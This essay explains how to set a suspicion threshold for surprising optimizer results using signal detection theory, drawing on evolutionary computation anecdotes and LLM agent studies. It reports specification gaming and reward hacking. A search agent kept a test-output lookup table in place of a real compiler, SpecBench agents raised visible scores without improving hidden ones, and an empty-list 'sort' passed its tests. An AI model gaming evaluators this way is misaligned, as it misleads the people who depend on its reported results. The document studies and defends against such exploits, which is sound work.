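# Exploit or discovery: setting the threshold of suspicion for surprising optimizer results

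## What is being decided, and the two ways to get it wrong

An optimizer is a program that looks for good solutions by producing many candidates, scoring them, and using the scores to choose what to try next. Evolutionary algorithms, reinforcement learners and searches driven by language models all work this way. The scores come from an evaluator, which may be code, a simulator, a test suite or a judge. Sometimes an optimizer returns a result that scores far better than anyone expected. The result may be a real advance, or it may score well only because the evaluator has a fault. Someone then has to decide what to do with it, usually without knowing which it is.

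Two cases from evolutionary computation, which breeds candidate solutions over many generations, began with the same suspicion and ended in opposite ways. Both appear in a 2020 collection by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, whose organizers picked 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions.

### Two results that looked too good

A multiplexer is a switch that uses a few address bits to select one of several data inputs and pass its value to the output. Babak Hodjat used the multiplexer problem to test EC-Star, a platform that spreads evolutionary search over many computers. The system returned solutions that seemed to have too few rules to do the job. The team assumed the search had found a bug in the scoring, so they tested every possible input to expose it. Every output was correct. By reading the code closely, they eventually found that the logic engine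 evaluates rules in a particular order. The evolved rules relied on that order to leave some conditions unstated, much as a person writes "otherwise" instead of spelling out all the remaining conditions.

Multiplexers are small enough to test on every input. The common version, with three address bits and eight data bits, has 2¹¹ = 2,048 input combinations. Gene Expression Programming's *Boolean 11-Multiplexer Problem*, a web page on another evolutionary method, describes runs that scored candidates on a random sample of 160 of them. A candidate with a perfect score on such a sample could still fail on any of the other 1,888, whereas passing all 2,048 rules out failure on any input, at least on the same engine.

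In the second case, from 1997, Robert Feldt at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg wanted to evolve control software for a system that stops landing aircraft. The aircraft catches a cable, and the software sets the brake pressure on two drums of tape attached to the cable. According to *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998), the controller had to handle aircraft of 4 to 25 tonnes arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second. It had to stop each one within 335 metres, put no more than 360 kilonewtons on the cable or tape, subject the pilot to no more than 2.8 g, and stay within the structural limits of the airframe. A simulator calculated the forces in each trial landing, and the scoring code turned violations into penalties, so a perfect controller would have a total penalty of zero.

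Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect controllers almost immediately, even for simulated heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he began to suspect the simulator. In Lehman and colleagues' account, the simulator miscalculated the force at the moment the hook catches the cable. When a controller produced a force larger than the computer could store, the stored value rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the cable, aircraft or pilot and gave the controller a perfect score, though the force would have been enormous in a real landing.

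Feldt's own earlier account differs on the mechanism. In *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (2002), he writes that the controllers returned "not-a-number", the value computers use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero, and that the simulator did not handle it correctly. A test for whether a force is above the limit comes out false for not-a-number, which is one way such a value can avoid a penalty. Feldt wrote this about five years after the event, while the collection, which he co-authored, came out about two decades after it, so the 2002 version is probably more reliable on the mechanism. The verdict is the same under either account, because the simulator mishandled an exceptional number and the controllers were useless for stopping aircraft.

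Feldt found the fault by tracing one simulated landing. He repaired it, reviewed the simulator for similar faults and restarted the experiment. His published results suggest how hard the task was without the fault. Of 80 evolved controllers, each tested on 10,000 simulated landings, the best failed 392 and the average controller failed about 1,299.

### Why search finds faults in evaluators

An evolutionary algorithm scores each candidate using a formula or procedure called the fitness function, then copies and varies the candidates with the best scores. It has no access to what its users want, so it treats a candidate that scores well through a fault exactly like one that scores well on merit.

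This matters because faults are often much easier to reach than good solutions. Lehman and colleagues describe a test of GenProg, a system that evolves bug fixes for programs. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave it a broken sorting program and a set of tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. Such a program is far simpler than one that sorts.

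The number of trials also matters. Each of Feldt's published runs kept 1,000 programs for 200 generations and scored each on 25 landings, or about 5 million simulated landings per run. Many of those programs were near-random combinations of arithmetic operations that no engineer would write. Feldt had translated an existing simulator from another programming language, and a person writing a brake controller by hand would have little reason to feed it a value that is not a number. Ordinary use can therefore go years without triggering a fault in how the simulator handles such values. A search that tries millions of odd inputs is likely to trigger it, and selection then spreads the exploit. Feldt reports that every program in the population soon used the exploit in the braking experiment.

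For this reason he had warned in 1998 that the evaluation environment is "a single point of failure". Every candidate passes through the same evaluator, so a fault there can corrupt all the results, and agreement among the top candidates is not evidence against such a fault.

Surprise alone is not enough to tell whether a result is an exploit or a discovery. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and they stress that it is subjective to the experimenter. Hodjat's team was surprised because it had underestimated how compact a correct solution could be, while Feldt was surprised because the simulator was wrong. The two situations looked much alike when the scores first came in.

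### The four outcomes

An *exploit* is a result that scores well because of a fault or gap in the evaluator but fails the purpose the evaluator stands in for. A *discovery* is a surprising result that serves that purpose. Every surprising high score is one or the other, because a result can score well and fail the purpose only if the evaluator has a fault or gap.

The decision is a detection problem, the kind that smoke alarms and medical tests address. The condition to detect is an exploit, and rejecting a result is like sounding the alarm.

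| | The result is an exploit | The result is a discovery |
|---|---|---|
| **Reject it** | Correct rejection | **False alarm**: a real advance goes in the bin |
| **Accept it** | **Miss**: a faulty result goes into use | Correct acceptance |

If Hodjat's team had discarded the compact multiplexer because they were suspicious of it, that would have been a false alarm. If Feldt had taken the first braking controllers at face value, that would have been a miss. A rule can avoid every miss by rejecting all surprising results, or every false alarm by accepting them all. But given the same evidence, a stricter rule produces fewer misses and more false alarms.

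Papers on automatic verifiers usually take "correct" as the condition to detect. An accepted exploit is therefore a "false positive" in those papers, but a miss in the table.

### The label depends on the purpose

The braking controllers are an easy case because nobody could want them. Other results change sides according to what they are for.

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections the user can rearrange. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) gives the frequencies as 10 and 1 kilohertz and notes that the circuit worked without a clock, the regular timing pulse that digital designs normally depend on. Thompson scored each candidate on a real chip instead of in a simulator, configuring the chip with the candidate and measuring how well it performed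 (*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, 1997).

After 5,000 generations the circuit separated the signals perfectly. But according to Lehman and colleagues, it worked only in the laboratory's temperature conditions and relied on manufacturing peculiarities of the particular chip on which it had evolved. When Thompson disabled elements with no connection to the main circuit, expecting no effect, performance got worse. The design seems to have used subtle electromagnetic coupling between parts that a circuit diagram would show as separate.

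If the purpose was to design a signal detector to manufacture and sell, the circuit is an exploit of a gap in the evaluator, which tested every candidate on one chip in one room. But Thompson's paper is a case study of hardware evolution, and it presents the freedom to go beyond conventional design methods as a feature of the experiment. If the purpose was to learn what evolution can do with the physics of a real chip, the circuit is a discovery, and its dependence on that physics is much of what makes it interesting.

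The thick lens is a similarly mixed case. A published paper had used a non-evolutionary optimizer and identified two families of solutions to a lens-design problem as probably optimal. Christian Gagné and his colleagues ran an evolutionary search on the same problem and beat both families by a factor of two. Their design met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick.

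As a lens to build, this design is an exploit, because the formal specification failed to rule out such a thickness. The group almost certainly cared about usable designs, since Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues (2007), in *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies*, entered their lens work in a contest for machine-made results that rival human ones. But the earlier paper had also claimed that its two families were likely to be the best solutions to a mathematical problem. As a test of that claim, the absurd lens is a valid counterexample and therefore a discovery.

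Even the multiplexer's compact rule set is correct only on an engine that evaluates rules in the order it relies on. Someone who wanted rules to use in a different engine might find that these failed there, and for that person the same solution would be an exploit.

### Write the purpose down first

If the label depends on the purpose, whoever judges a result can change the label by changing the purpose. A team can accept a result it likes by deciding afterwards that it only wanted a proof of concept, or reject one it dislikes by adding a requirement that nobody had mentioned. The working rule is therefore to write down the purpose before judging the result, and preferably before running the search.

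Dependability engineering, the study of when a system deserves trust, has long had a version of this point. In *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability*, Feldt (2002) observes that failure has no meaning without a specification, and that when behaviour and specification disagree, either one may be wrong. Hindsight is another reason to write the purpose down in advance, before knowledge of the result can influence it. Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know how it turned out. The braking controllers look like an obvious exploit to someone who already knows about the overflow, and the multiplexer looks like an obvious success to someone who has had the rule order explained.

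A fair objection is that a written purpose will have gaps, just as a fitness function does. Nobody writes "no lens thicker than a metre" into a specification, because nobody imagines needing to. Lehman and colleagues make the same point about fitness functions, which often leave out what experts know implicitly, so a search can return designs so ridiculous that no one thought to exclude them.

A statement of what the team wants will have fewer gaps if it describes a use instead of listing constraints. "A lens system that a workshop can make and mount in a camera" excludes 20 metres of glass, even if nobody foresaw such a design. "A detector that works on any chip of this model, in an ordinary range of temperatures" settles whether Thompson's circuit qualifies. If the statement still doesn't cover a case, the honest course is to amend it openly and apply the amendment to every candidate, including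 the team's favourites.

### Accept, reject or check

Once the purpose is fixed, the team can accept the result and use it, reject it, or run a *verification*, meaning a further check, independent of the original score, of whether the result serves its purpose. Hodjat's exhaustive test and Feldt's trace of a single landing were both verifications, and they kept each team from making the error it was exposed to. Verification is not always the right choice, though, because it takes time and effort.

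A rational choice among the actions starts from the *probability of exploit*, *p*, which is how likely this particular result is to be an exploit, given everything known about it. It combines a base rate with the likelihood ratios of the evidence. The *base rate*, π, is the share of exploits among results of the same kind, before anyone has looked closely at this one. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the result is an exploit than if it is a discovery. An example of such evidence would be nearly perfect scores in the first few generations of a hard problem.

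The choice also depends on three losses: *R* from rejecting a discovery, *D* from deploying an exploit, and *V* from running one verification. These determine the *suspicion threshold* for *p*. If no check is available, the threshold is a single probability of exploit above which the team should reject the result. With a check, it becomes a pair of probabilities, and the team should check when *p* lies between them. If the check itself can be wrong, the threshold also depends on how often it passes an exploit and how often it fails a discovery.

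## Calculating the threshold from probabilities and costs

Suppose a team has a surprising result, cannot check it further, and must accept or reject it. Once the team has assigned a cost to each kind of error, the choice depends only on the probability *p* that the result is an exploit.

### The rule when no check is available

Rejecting the result does harm only if it is a discovery. The probability of that is 1 − *p* and the loss is *R*, so rejecting costs (1 − *p*)*R* on average. Accepting does harm only if the result is an exploit, so it costs *pD* on average. The team should reject when accepting costs more:

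*pD* > (1 − *p*)*R*, which rearranges to *p* > *R*/(*R* + *D*).

The right-hand side is the suspicion threshold. If a team would lose 50 units by discarding a discovery and 200 by deploying an exploit, its threshold is 50/250, or 0.2. When the probability of an exploit is 0.2, discarding and deploying the result have the same expected loss of 40 units (0.8 × 50 and 0.2 × 200). A later section covers how to estimate these losses.

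The threshold depends only on the ratio of the losses, so losses of 5 and 20 would give the same threshold as 50 and 200. Equal losses would give a threshold of 0.5, so someone who rejects a result only when it is "probably" an exploit is treating the two errors as equally bad, perhaps without realizing it. With losses of 50 and 200, the team should reject a result that has a 30% chance of being an exploit, even though it is more than twice as likely to be a discovery. The expected loss is 60 from accepting it and 35 from rejecting it.

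Before the team has examined a result, *p* is the base rate, π. If 30% of surprising results of this kind are exploits, a team with no other evidence should reject them all, at an average cost of 35 each. If only 10% are exploits, it should accept them all, at an average cost of 20 each. Evidence about the individual result can improve on both of these crude policies.

### From a probability to a likelihood ratio

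Evidence is easiest to add in terms of odds, meaning a probability divided by its complement. A probability of 0.2 is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. In this form, Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

*p*/(1 − *p*) = π/(1 − π) × likelihood ratio.

The threshold in odds is *R*/*D*. Substituting that and moving the base rate to the other side gives the rule in the form that detection theory uses. Reject when

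likelihood ratio > ((1 − π)/π) × (*R*/*D*).

With π = 0.3, the required ratio is (0.7/0.3) × (50/200), or about 0.58. A ratio below 1 means that the evidence favours discovery, so this team should accept a result only if the evidence is at least 1.7 times as probable for a discovery as for an exploit. It should therefore reject some results whose evidence slightly favours discovery.

With π = 0.1 and the same costs, the required ratio becomes 9 × 0.25, or 2.25, so the evidence now has to point towards an exploit before the team should reject the result. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 falls between the two requirements. It raises *p* to about 0.39 if the base rate is 0.3, well above the threshold of 0.2, but only to about 0.14 if the base rate is 0.1. The team should therefore reject the result at the higher base rate but not at the lower one.

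The rule compares two probabilities because the improbability of the evidence under one explanation is not enough to favor another. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, discuss a group of stars that lie close together in the sky. They argue that the probability of the grouping arising by chance, however small, is not by itself evidence of another cause. Similarly, a nearly perfect score in the first few generations of a search may be very rare among discoveries, but it is evidence of an exploit only if it is less rare among exploits.

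So far the two correct decisions have cost nothing. The general rule assigns a value to each of the four outcomes. In the version that Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter by a psychologist at New York University, derives for an ideal observer, the cost ratio becomes a ratio of differences. Translated to this problem, it says to reject when

likelihood ratio ≥ ((1 − π)/π) × (value of accepting a discovery − value of rejecting it) / (value of rejecting an exploit − value of accepting it).

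The upper difference is *R* and the lower one is *D*. If accepting a discovery brings in 40 and rejecting one wastes 10 of work, *R* is 50. If rejecting an exploit is worth nothing and accepting one loses 200, *D* is 200. Using differences helps avoid the common mistake of counting the forgone 40 twice, once in *R* and again as a benefit of accepting.

### Where the rule came from

The idea that the right amount of evidence depends on the consequences is much older than optimizers. Neyman and Pearson recall that the French mathematician Laplace considered how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner. They write that whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and current ethical views. Mathematicians can show how to control the two risks, but striking the balance "must be left to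 the investigator".

Signal detection theory grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s, and its first papers were about signals sent through noisy channels. *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) describes an observer who receives a varying voltage for a fixed time and must decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. Psychologists adopted the theory for experiments on sight and hearing, and others have since applied it to screening baggage and reading medical images.

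Those two applications resemble this problem. As Landy points out, bombs and tumours are rare, which is a reason to demand strong evidence before raising the alarm, but missing one can be disastrous, which is a reason to act on weak evidence. In the running example with π = 0.1, the low base rate multiplies the required ratio by 9 and the seriousness of a miss divides it by 4.

### A worked example with noisy evidence

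To see how many errors the rule makes, suppose the team combines everything it knows about a result into one suspicion score, *x*. The score might reflect how early the optimizer reached the high score, how odd the candidate looks and how it behaves on unusual inputs. Some discoveries look more suspicious than some exploits, so the two groups' suspicion scores overlap.

The standard model assumes that the scores of discoveries follow a normal, bell-shaped curve and that those of exploits follow another of the same width, shifted upwards. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is *d*′, pronounced "d prime". It expresses how well the score separates exploits from discoveries. If discoveries average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, exploits average *d*′, and dividing the height of one curve by the height of the other gives the likelihood ratio at any score:

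likelihood ratio at *x* = exp(*d*′*x* − *d*′²/2).

The ratio rises steadily with *x*, so a requirement on the ratio is equivalent to a cut-off on the score. Writing β for the required ratio and taking logarithms gives the cut-off *c*:

*c* = *d*′/2 + (ln β)/*d*′.

The first term is the midpoint between the two averages, where the curves cross and the evidence favours neither side. The second moves the cut-off away from the midpoint to allow for the base rate and the costs. The effects of the base rate and the costs add because the logarithm of a product is a sum. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the formula without the first term because it measures the cut-off from the midpoint.

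Let *d*′ be 1.5. With π = 0.3, β is 0.58 and the cut-off is 0.75 − 0.36, or about 0.39. Rejecting every result that scores above it produces false alarms for about 35% of discoveries and misses about 13% of exploits. The average cost per result is

0.7 × 50 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 200 × 0.13, or about 20 before rounding the error rates.

Rejecting everything would cost 35 and accepting everything 60, so the evidence is worth about 15 per result to this team.

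With π = 0.1, the cut-off rises to about 1.29. False alarms fall to about 10%, misses rise to about 42%, and the average cost is about 12.8. This miss rate is acceptable, even though each miss costs 200, because exploits are now rare and a stricter rule would mostly catch discoveries. Keeping the old cut-off of 0.39 would bring the average cost to 18.3, only slightly less than the 20 for accepting everything unread.

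The percentages depend on the evidence following two equal normal curves, which real evidence may not do. The likelihood ratio rule does not require this, and it works equally well for a yes-or-no sign and a continuous score.

### A better detector and a moved threshold

A graph called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows two different things a team can do if it is unhappy with its error rates. The horizontal axis shows the false-alarm rate, and the vertical axis shows the hit rate, which here is the share of exploits the team rejects, or one minus the miss rate. Each cut-off gives one point. Lowering the cut-off from very high to very low traces a curve from the bottom left corner, where the team accepts everything, to the top right, where it rejects everything.

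Moving the threshold only moves the team along its curve. In the running example, raising the cut-off from 0.39 to 0.75 lowers false alarms from 35% to 23% but raises misses from 13% to 23%. At π = 0.3, the average cost rises from 20.2, the minimum on this curve, to 21.5.

A better detector puts the team on a different curve, closer to the top left corner, which represents catching every exploit with no false alarms. If more informative evidence raised *d*′ from 1.5 to 2, the best cut-off would give about 23% false alarms and 10% misses. Both rates would fall, and the average cost would drop to about 14.3. So when a team says it has become "more careful", its misses may have fallen because it gathers better evidence or because it rejects more results of every kind.

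A team can estimate *d*′ from counts of past cases. In Landy's worked example, an observer detected the signal in 47 of the 60 trials that contained one and reported a signal in 21 of the 60 that did not. Converting the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into positions on a standard normal curve gives 0.784 and −0.385, and subtracting the second from the first gives a *d*′ of about 1.17. A team could do the same for its own judgements using a set of results whose true status it later learned.

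Small samples can distort *d*′. If a reviewer has rejected all of 20 known exploits, the hit rate is 100% and the formula gives an infinite *d*′. A common correction adds half a case to each cell of the outcome table, which keeps the estimated hit rate below 100% and *d*′ finite.

*d*′ is easier to interpret when converted to the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen exploit has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen discovery. This probability is about 86% for a *d*′ of 1.5 and about 92% for a *d*′ of 2.

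### When the base rate is unknown

The calculations above require a value for π, and a team that has just started using a new optimizer may have little idea what it is. The next section explains how to estimate π, but a team can also choose a cut-off that does not require knowing it.

Treating the two possibilities as equally likely is a strong assumption about π, even though it sounds neutral. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (Botzer, Meyer and colleagues) lists it among the standard alternatives, as Laplace's decision rule. In the running example, this assumption lowers the required ratio to 0.25 and the cut-off to −0.17, so the team rejects 57% of discoveries. If the true base rate is 0.1, the cost is 26.6 per result, which is higher than the cost of accepting everything.

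The minimax rule instead makes the worst possible average cost as small as it can be. For any fixed cut-off the average cost is

(1 − π) × *R* × false-alarm rate + π × *D* × miss rate.

As the base rate π goes from 0 to 1, the average cost moves in a straight line from *R* × false-alarm rate to *D* × miss rate, so the worst case is whichever end is higher. Moving the cut-off lowers one end and raises the other. The worst case is therefore smallest where the two ends are equal. With *R* = 50, *D* = 200 and *d*′ = 1.5, they are equal at a cut-off of about 0.23, with 41% false alarms and 10% misses. The average cost is then about 20.4 at every base rate.

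With this guarantee, the team cannot benefit when the base rate is more favorable than the worst case. The minimax cut-off is the one that would be best if π were about 0.35, the hardest base rate for this team. At π = 0.3, its cost is only 0.2 higher than the best rule's. At π = 0.1, its cost is 20.4, compared with 12.8 for the best rule, and it does slightly worse than accepting everything.

A team usually knows something about π and can apply the same reasoning to a range. If it is confident that π lies between 0.05 and 0.15, the cut-off for 0.15 has the smallest worst-case average cost, because 0.15 is the hardest base rate in that range. With that cut-off, the average cost is at most 16 anywhere in the range.

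The Neyman–Pearson rule instead caps one error rate. For instance, the team might decide to reject no more than 5% of discoveries, then catch as many exploits as that limit allows. According to the *Neyman-Pearson lemma* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, when two competing hypotheses are both fully specified, a test based on the likelihood ratio is the most powerful of all tests with the same significance level. Here, this means that no other rule with the same false-alarm rate misses fewer exploits. All the rules in this section therefore compare the likelihood ratio with a cut-off and differ only in where they set it.

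The cap needs neither a base rate nor costs, which makes it attractive when people cannot agree on them, or when a regulator or contract fixes a permitted error rate. However, the errors still have costs. In the running example, a 5% cap on false alarms puts the cut-off at 1.64 and lets through 56% of exploits. At π = 0.3 the average cost is 35.2, marginally worse than discarding every result. A team that knew the base rate and still chose this cap would be acting as if losing a discovery were about 1.6 times as bad as deploying an exploit, even though it had estimated the loss to be only a quarter as bad.

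Capping misses at 5% suits these costs better, but it rejects 56% of discoveries. The table gives each rule's average cost per result for *d*′ = 1.5.

| Rule | Cut-off | False alarms | Misses | Cost if π = 0.3 | Cost if π = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | none | 0% | 100% | 60 | 20 |
| Reject everything | none | 100% | 0% | 35 | 45 |
| Best for π = 0.3 | 0.39 | 35% | 13% | 20.2 | 18.3 |
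| Best for π = 0.1 | 1.29 | 10% | 42% | 28.5 | 12.8 |
| Treat π as 0.5 | −0.17 | 57% | 5% | 22.7 | 26.6 |
| Minimax | 0.23 | 41% | 10% | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| False alarms capped at 5% | 1.64 | 5% | 56% | 35.2 | 13.4 |
| Misses capped at 5% | −0.14 | 56% | 5% | 22.5 | 26.1 |

A cap also limits what the team can claim about any one result. Neyman and Pearson present their tests as rules of behaviour that keep the user from being wrong too often in the long run. They say that such a rule gives no information about whether the hypothesis is true in a particular case. To say how likely a particular result is to be an exploit, the team has to assume a base rate, even a rough one.

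Most teams would probably do best to use a range for π and plan for the least favorable value in it. Capping one error rate makes sense when someone has a real reason for the chosen limit, rather than using 5% out of habit.

### How well people set thresholds

Few teams do this arithmetic. Most rely on experienced people to become more suspicious when exploits are common or costly. Experiments suggest that people adjust in the right direction but usually too little, and that they respond less to costs than to probabilities.

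Botzer and colleagues asked 72 industrial engineering students to run a simulated quality-control system. A warning light turned red or green for each product, and the student decided whether to produce it. The students also set the light's threshold, and could reset it after every 10 products. They knew the penalties and the probability of a fault, which was either 15% or 85%. In some batches students lost 120 points for a miss and 50 for a false alarm, and in others the penalties were reversed.

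The best threshold, measured as the logarithm of the required likelihood ratio (ln β), rises by about 1.7 when false alarms become the costlier error. The students raised theirs by less than 0.5 on average, and practice did not bring them closer to the right adjustment for costs.

How much they adjusted the threshold for the fault probability depended on what the display showed. One group saw predictive values for the threshold they were considering, which are the probability of a fault after a red light and of a sound product after a green one. This group adjusted by nearly the right amount. A second group saw the hit rate and related figures, which are the usual way to describe a detector, and a third saw nothing extra. Both of these groups adjusted much too little. The first group lost 8.7 points per product on average, while the group with no extra information lost 11.8.

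A second experiment, with 57 students, compared the effects of costs and probabilities more directly. The best ln β was initially 1.72, and the researchers then changed either the fault probability or the penalties by enough to move it to −0.86. Students who saw predictive values started at 1.3. They overshot to −1.61 when the probability changed, but moved only to 0.39 when the penalties changed.

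Many students said afterwards that they had aimed for about 95% confidence in one of the light's two signals and about 85% in the other. Botzer and colleagues suspect that students found it hard to accept that a good threshold can have a mediocre predictive value. In the running example, with π = 0.3, the best cut-off rejects about half of all results, and only 52% of those it rejects are exploits. A reviewer who learned that nearly half of the rejected results had been good would probably want to loosen the rule, even though the cut-off is already the best one.

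The participants were students playing for a few dollars, and they were given the probabilities. But the pattern is old, and Landy describes it as the typical finding in detection experiments. Observers move their criterion towards the best position but stop short of it, which researchers call "conservatism". One proposed explanation is that people distort probabilities. Another is that their behaviour is optimal for evidence that does not follow the normal distributions researchers assume.

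In *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, Ackermann and Landy (2015) tested the first explanation. Their subjects looked for a faint target that could appear in either of two places, with different probabilities and rewards. A separate task, in which they chose between gambles, measured how each subject weighted money and chance. Even allowing for those weights, the subjects' criteria were not close to optimal. The best predictor of a subject's criterion was how steeply the subjective gain rose as the criterion moved away from neutral. People seem to shift their criterion when they can sense a gain from doing so. The researchers excluded a subject who had calculated the expected value of each gamble, so the result describes people who judge by feel.

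If that account is right, under-adjustment will often do little harm. In the running example, a team that moves only halfway from the neutral cut-off of 0.75 to the best one has an average cost of 20.5 per result instead of 20.2. Under-adjustment does more harm when the costs are very unequal. Suppose deploying an exploit costs 2,000 instead of 200, with π still at 0.3. The best cut-off is then −1.14, and the average cost is 33. Moving only halfway there raises the average cost to 47, which is worse than the 35 from rejecting everything.

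## Estimating how often a surprising result is an exploit

In the running example, raising the base rate π from 0.1 to 0.3 reversed the decision, so a team needs a defensible estimate of π. The usual method is to take similar past results whose status is now known and calculate the share that were exploits. The main difficulty is deciding which results are similar.

### Choosing which past results to count

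Statisticians call the group of past cases a *reference class*. For a surprising result, the class should contain other surprising results from the same optimizer and evaluator, at about the same stage of the search. The exploit rate can differ greatly if any of these changes.

Every evaluator has its own faults. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents spent 100 steps improving programs on two sets of tasks. On Kernel-Bench, the agent saw how fast a piece of GPU code ran on its own, while the researchers privately measured whether it sped up the training of a whole model. On ALE-Bench, the agent saw its score on a few test cases, and the researchers kept the full set private. They counted a hack whenever the visible score improved and the private one did not. The share of hacks was 73.8% on Kernel-Bench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench.

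The ranking of models by exploit rate depended on the evaluator. Without countermeasures, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest exploit rate of three models on Kernel-Bench (84.0%) and the lowest on ALE-Bench (33.3%). GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest on Kernel-Bench (70.5%) and the highest on ALE-Bench (55.7%). The ALE-Bench figures come from only ten tasks and have wide error margins, so the reversal may be partly chance. Still, it is a reason to estimate the rate for each pair of optimizer and evaluator instead of labelling one model honest and another not.

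A surprising result is more likely to be an exploit later in the search, because easy genuine gains tend to come first. On Kernel-Bench, the gap between success on the visible and private measures was 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and 57.8 after 100.

A published rate also depends on the purpose the results were judged against. Some code in the Kernel-Bench count may really have run faster on its own but made up too little of the training time to matter. A team that wants a fast component for another program could count such code as a discovery.

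A reference class that matches on every condition may contain only a handful of cases. The team then has to relax a condition, and matching on the evaluator is probably the last one to relax, since the faults are in the evaluator.

### Why top scores have their own rate

Zhao and colleagues describe a search for a C compiler that dropped a real compiler for an exploit. The real compiler, an early candidate of 7,900 lines, passed 53% of the tests the agent could see and 43% of the hidden ones. A later candidate only looked up stored outputs in a 2,900-line table, which the agent had made by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the lookup table because its visible score was higher.

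Deliberate exploits like this were rare among the programs that Zhao and colleagues inspected. More often, features passed their own tests but failed when combined. A random sample of candidates would seldom include a lookup table, but a team usually looks at the top scorers, where exploits are probably more common.

Exploits can be much more common among surprising results than among all candidates. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of a search's candidates are exploits, and that half of the exploits and 1% of the legitimate candidates score high enough to surprise the team. In 1,000 candidates, that makes 10 surprising exploits and about 10 surprising legitimate results. About half of the surprising results are therefore exploits, which is 25 times the rate among all candidates.

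The best result of a search is more likely to be an exploit when the search covers more candidates. If each candidate independently has a 2% chance of being an exploit, and exploits always outscore legitimate solutions, the winner is an exploit in 18% of runs with 10 candidates and 87% of runs with 100. Real candidates are not independent, because they descend from one another, but the chance still rises with the length of the search. A team that examines only winners should estimate π from past winners.

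### Counting everything the evaluator passed

Few studies grade every result that an evaluator let through. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* for Aletheia, a mathematics agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model. In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on the 700 problems still marked as open in Thomas Bloom's public database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aletheia writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and its built-in AI verifier reads them and serves as the evaluator. The verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct.

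Mathematicians then graded all 212. They found 12 ambiguous, for example because the question itself was open-ended. The other 200 divided as follows.

| Outcome | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct answer to a misread question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, but the solution was already in the literature | 8 | 4% |
| Correct and seemingly new | 5 | 2.5% |

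Only 13 answers were correct and addressed the intended question. The other 187 also passed the verifier, so a team that accepted every answer that passed would have to put π at about 0.94.

That figure combines two problems with different remedies. The 137 flawed answers are plain errors, which a competent reader can find by checking the argument. The 50 answers to misread questions are much closer to the exploits in earlier sections, because their proofs are valid. To find them, someone has to compare the question Aletheia answered with the one Erdős meant to ask. Rechecking the proofs will not expose them, just as rerunning GenProg's sorting test would not expose the program that returned an empty list.

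Most of the misreadings came from technical terms with several accepted meanings, since nobody had given Aletheia the conventions listed on Bloom's site. Others came from errors on the site or in Erdős's own writing. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial question that the site had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts pointed out that his wording was flawed. This can happen without the agent looking for loopholes. A misread question is often easier than the intended one, so misreadings are likely to be overrepresented among the answers with valid proofs.

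Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 (79%) addressed the wrong question. This is the more useful base rate for a team that already has a reliable way to check proofs. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, makes the general point that a proof can pass a check without capturing the intended problem or contributing anything new.

Whether the 8 answers already in the literature count as successes depends on the purpose. Aletheia found an existing solution for five of the 8 problems, and for the other three it produced a correct solution that people later found was already in print. All 8 help bring the database up to date. If the purpose was new mathematics, only the 5 seemingly new answers count, and the exploit rate among the technically correct answers rises from 79% to 92%. Three of those 5 settle only one part of a multi-part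 problem.

These counts also changed as checking continued. The 13 was substantially higher and the 5 was 9 until the team searched the literature further and consulted outside experts. Feng and colleagues still describe their classification as an upper bound on novelty. A team that estimates π from its first round of checks will therefore tend to underestimate it, because the exploits that take longest to recognize are still counted as discoveries. There is a smaller error in the other direction, because the mathematicians who did the first round of grading worked quickly, were mostly not specialists, and may have rejected a few sound proofs.

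The misreading rate is specific to this optimizer and evaluator. Another Google DeepMind system worked on conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences that had been translated into Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark built on the same conjectures, reports that a human reviewed all 44 that the system resolved and found no mistranslations. When a statement is fixed in a formal language before the search, the optimizer cannot choose its own interpretation.

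### When discoveries are rare

A base rate can be high because exploits are common or because discoveries are rare. If one attempt has a probability *e* of producing a surprising exploit and a probability *g* of producing a discovery, then

π = *e*/(*e* + *g*).

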